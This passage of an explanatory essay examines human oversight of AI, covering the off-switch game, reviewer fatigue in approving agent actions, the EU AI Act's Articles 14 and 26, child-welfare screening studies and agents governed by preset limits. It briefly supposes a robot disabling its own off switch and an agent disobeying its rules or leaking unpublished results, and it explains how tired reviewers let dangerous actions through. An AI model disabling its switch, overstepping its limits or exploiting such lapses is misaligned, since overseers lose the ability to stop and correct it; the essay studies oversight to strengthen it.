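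Designers could deliberately keep a machine uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating its uncertainty makes it less useful. It may be better to treat asking permission and keeping a working off switch as separate requirements. The off-switch game treats any action taken without asking as bypassing oversight, whether the robot disables its switch or picks up a mug. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot would be practically useless if it asked before touching every object, and that a robot can act without asking and still stop when told. That would be management by exception, which requires a person to notice a mistake in time to stop the robot.

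### What repeated questions cost

The off-switch game also assumes that the overseer's attention stays constant, so her next answer is as reliable as her first however often the robot asks. Suppose instead that her attention fades as the testers' did in Anthropic's trial, so that she stops 17% of bad actions early in a session and 5% later. In the worked example, if she refuses no good actions, asking her adds 6 × 0.17, or about 1.0, at the start and 0.3 later. If each question subtracts 0.5, the robot should ask early and stop asking later, even though the actions are just as dangerous.

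*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of the code and commented 28% less. Some may have reasonably come to trust the agents, but the paper argues that the drop in effort is too large for that alone to explain.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how such fatigue affects safety. An automatic guard scored 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Of the dangerous actions, 57% got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of all actions. These results depend on the assumed rate of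 fatigue, so the best share to send to a real reviewer could be quite different.

When deciding whether to ask a question, an agent should therefore consider how much asking will worsen the user's later answers. If a harmless prompt takes two seconds but makes the user slightly less likely to catch a dangerous command an hour later, an agent that counts only the two seconds will ask too often. To apply Horvitz's rule properly, the agent would need an estimate of how reliable the user's next answer will be. Developers could get this estimate by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for testing reviewers.

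## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems will not be allowed to decide for themselves whether people can stop them, as the robot in the off-switch game does. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it, as a bank does when it buys software to score loan applicants. Most of the duty is in Article 14, which is based on the assumption that people who can overrule a machine will generally do so when they should. Studies of people in that position have produced conflicting results.

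### Which systems Article 14 covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways in which a system can be high-risk. One is through product safety law, if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Many medical devices are in this group. The other is through a list of uses in eight areas:

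- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and elections

Only the listed uses within an area count as high-risk, so a personnel department's software for ranking job applicants is included but its software for booking meeting rooms is not.

Missiles, airliners and robotaxis mostly fall outside Article 14, because the Act excludes military systems and leaves aircraft and road vehicles to their own safety laws. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments in 2026 also moved AI in machinery out of most of the high-risk rules and into machinery law. An algorithm that evaluates platform drivers would probably fall under the Act's high-risk employment category, as well as the Platform Work Directive.

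Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk class. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager makes every final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting applications to a common format, but not if they profile people.

General-purpose systems can also be high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes the listed uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the chatbot to choose candidates. The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

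### What the overseer must be able to do

The amended law, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, lets providers build oversight measures into a system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. They must enable the people who oversee it to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
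- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

A recruiter who oversees ranking software might therefore need to know that it handles career breaks badly, and to see what lowered a candidate's score. She must also be able to interview someone the software ranked last and halt the software if its rankings stop making sense.

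The words "safe state" matter because stopping a machine can itself be dangerous. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the pilots were left flying an aircraft whose behavior they did not understand.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it requires only awareness, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who had heard of security problems with software agents were more likely than others to approve actions without checking them closely.

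Article 14 obliges the provider to make oversight possible but places no duty on the overseer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, and neither article limits an overseer's workload. If a bank assigned one trained officer to check 5,000 loan decisions in an eight-hour day, the officer would have less than six seconds for each. A court might hold that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text sets no minimum.

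### The two-person rule

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying people by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%, so the rule depends heavily on the word "separately". Even reviewers who work apart may make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

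EU or national law can lift the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. One reason is that a police officer may have only minutes to act. But the protection may then be missing where a mistake does the most harm, since a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### When the duties apply

The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

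Many systems will be exempt for longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley explains that the exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. A recruitment program that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold in 2031 without meeting Article 14 if its design had not changed significantly. Companies update AI software often, so they and regulators will probably argue about which changes are significant.

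The amendments also softened a separate duty, which has applied since February 2025, for providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now the Commission and national governments must support them in developing that understanding. Once Article 26 applies, it will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems.

### The missing standards

A company can try to comply with Article 14 without a technical standard, but it has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means. Following a harmonised standard is safer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards bodies write and publish the standard, and the Commission then checks it against the Act. If the Commission accepts the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system meeting it complies with the requirements it covers.

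The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. An earlier draft had failed its approval vote and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the trade union publication *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026). EN 18286 covers how providers manage quality, not how people oversee a system.

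The oversight standard is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It has sections on how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases where nobody can intervene in real time. For biometric identification, it covers ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

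These topics address gaps in the law. Article 14, for example, sets no minimum time for a decision, yet the safety driver in Tempe would have had only two to four seconds to make one even if she had been watching the road.

Companies can meanwhile consult a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also drafted *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

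Committees that most citizens have never heard of will therefore determine much of what the duty means in practice. Anyone who wants to read the draft on oversight must pay at least €105.20. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open.

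### Screeners who corrected an algorithm

The best evidence for the law's assumption comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners take telephone reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county will investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used public records to give them a score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home later.

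For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some families' past contact with child welfare services, so it displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the software should have shown. It found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

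The screeners did not catch every mistake, but they did better than research on automation bias would lead one to expect. One likely reason is that the fault affected only the score, so they could still look up the correct family history in the county's records.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed screeners. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated was 9% with screeners making the decisions, and would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone. Screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for things the tool could not take into account. The county later supplied corrected data, and the main result held in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

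The county never let the tool decide alone, so the 20% comes from a calculation. A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were better. If screeners dismissed a report about a child in danger, the gap might shrink while the child came to harm.

Algorithms can also help correct people's mistakes, just as the Allegheny screeners corrected their tool's. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in American child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The study suggests that a low score may have led workers to see a Black child as they would other low-risk children.

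### Professionals who did not

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reached a much less encouraging result. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair.

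The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias but were still affected by the participants' own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

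The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people did better than the tool would have done alone, and found that people removed about half of the gap. The Joint Research Centre tested whether people would stop a biased system from affecting the outcome. Even the Allegheny screeners would not have fully met that standard, because a 9% gap remained, although part of it may reflect real differences between cases.

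Whether a reviewer can catch an error also depends on its type. A screener who sees a high score beside a nearly empty family record has a reason to doubt the score, but discrimination seldom shows in a single case. Suppose software shortlists 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted ten of the 50 women it rejected. A recruiter who reads one rejected woman's application therefore has a one in five chance of looking at an unjust rejection, but nothing in the file marks it as unjust. A count of all 200 decisions by sex would reveal the problem.

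The setting may explain some of the rest. Allegheny's screeners worked with one tool for years and were deciding about real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues had warned that call workers might behave differently with hypothetical calls in a laboratory. Professionals in an experiment may take less care than they would at work, but they may also feel less pressure to please an employer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

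Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that oversight is meant to reduce risk, and that an overseer can do this only if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the recruiter and to the AI Act.

| Condition | For the recruiter | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can interview a candidate the software ranked last. | Article 14 requires the means to override and stop. Article 26 requires authority. |
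| Access to the facts | She can read the application and knows where the software tends to fail. | Article 14 requires that she can understand the system and interpret its output. |
| Self-control | She is not too tired, rushed or distracted to act on her own judgement. | Article 14 mentions automation bias, and Article 26 requires support. |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to find unfair rankings, not just clear the queue. | Neither article mentions this directly. |

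Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Effective oversight therefore needs someone who is responsible and also wants the right things.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had causal power because they could reject the advice. They probably lacked access to the most important fact, the pattern across cases. Their interviews also suggest that many did not see preventing discrimination as their main task. The Allegheny screeners had better information, and their job was to judge each family's risk. These differences fit the results, although neither study was designed to test the four conditions.

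The missing intention is the hardest thing for a law to ensure. A company can write "check for discrimination" in a job description and then reward staff for the number of vacancies they fill. An inspector who looked only at the software and the training certificates would miss this conflict.

### Whether oversight duties excuse bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may disagree with the algorithm, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence he reviewed suggested people usually cannot do.

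In his view, an overseer does harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency might reject a tool that wrongly denies benefits to one applicant in ten if it ran alone, but buy it if an official signs off on each decision. If the official catches few of the errors, most of those applicants are still denied benefits. The agency and the vendor can then blame the official, much as Uber's safety driver was the only person to face charges over the crash in Tempe.

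Being able to override a family's score also doesn't let a screener decide whether Allegheny County should score families at all. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that child welfare agencies can themselves harm families through excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that tools like Allegheny's build in these biases.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

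The AI Act avoids part of this problem. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human reviews its output, and its provider must meet separate requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. Article 14 presents oversight mainly as a way to address the risks that remain after those requirements are met. Once the rules apply, a provider therefore cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate system on the ground that someone will check it.

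The Act also has some institutional checks. From December 2027, certain deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to a regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from an EU database. These checks resemble the first half of Green's proposal, but the public cannot approve or reject the system.

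Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, answers the doubts about overseers differently in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023). Democracies do not assume that officials are reliable, so they limit their terms, make them give reasons and have them decide in groups. Laux would treat overseers the same way, keeping human oversight without relying on one person alone.

The Allegheny studies are also a counterpoint to Green's argument, because they show that overseers can help. But Green asks for evidence, not for the removal of people, so under his rule Allegheny could cite these studies to defend its screeners. A bank that relied on its loan officers to remove discrimination would find it harder to defend them, given the Joint Research Centre's findings.

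### How to tell whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that regulators can test documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against fixed standards, but cannot easily test effective oversight this way. With a checklist, they can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but not whether she would notice a bad recommendation.

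To learn whether an overseer notices bad recommendations, someone has to plant some and count how many she catches. A checklist would have passed every tester in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts because they all had the power to refuse, yet most approved the dangerous command.

Such tests are expensive, and each result holds only for similar people with a similar workload. An overseer who catches 80% of planted errors in a quiet week may catch far fewer when her employer doubles her caseload. Regulators could still ask deployers of the riskiest systems to run these tests from time to time. Article 14 sets no minimum score, so even a deployer with good data would not know whether 80% was enough.

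### Agents whose limits people set beforehand

Article 14 requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". A recruiter can study a ranking before she acts on it, but a software agent may take hundreds of actions without waiting for anyone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent answers her messages, schedules meetings and declines requests dozens of times an hour. At 40 messages an hour, checking each for one minute would take more than five hours of an eight-hour day. A weekly summary would be quicker to read but might not reveal that the agent had told a journalist about unpublished results.

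Baum and colleagues propose that she do much of her oversight before the agent starts. She would write a "normative agenda" of rules, limits, values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to her. For example, the agent could confirm routine meetings on its own but would have to pass on every message from a journalist. Afterwards she would read the logs and revise the agenda.

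She would have to spell out things that a human assistant would already know, as a commander must when giving a machine an aim instead of an order. An agent might reply politely and accurately to every message and still damage the group by repeatedly declining invitations from its most important partner. The replies would defeat her purpose even though each one followed the rules. Baum and colleagues therefore apply the tracking condition of meaningful human control to people's long-term plans and values as well as their immediate intentions.

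The arrangement can fail if the leader leaves something out of the agenda, the software misinterprets it, the agent disobeys it, or the leader misses the problem in the logs. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer to others for the result even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That is reasonable if answering for the result means explaining it and putting things right, but it would be unfair to give her all the blame when the developer controls how the agent interprets her instructions.

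An agent that only handles mail is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that hires people would be. The Commission's draft guidelines also stop providers from avoiding the rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent reads applications, another scores them and a third sends rejections, the three count as a single high-risk system. More specific guidance may take a while. Uuk reports that the Act's advisory forum discussed AI agents on 16 November 2026 only as a possible topic for future work.

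Baum and colleagues think their proposal is arguably compatible with Article 14. The text partly supports this view, since it allows measures that providers build in before use and adjusts the duty to the system's autonomy. The draft standard also covers review after the event. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop the system, and a list of limits does not enable them to do so. Limits set beforehand can therefore meet part of the legal requirement, but probably not all of it.

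The experiments on software agents suggest that exact limits on each request are more useful than standing rules. The standing rules in Yan's study mostly sent the decision back to the user and helped little. The exact limits that Yang and colleagues added to each request worked much better, probably because software could apply them without asking a tired person.

A limit can also give the overseer more time. Suppose a hiring agent reviews 300 applications overnight. If it sends rejections and fills the interview slots immediately, the recruiter can apologise to a rejected candidate in the morning but may have no slot left to offer. If she has forbidden it to send anything before noon, she has the morning to read the log, count how many men and women it chose, and stop it if necessary.
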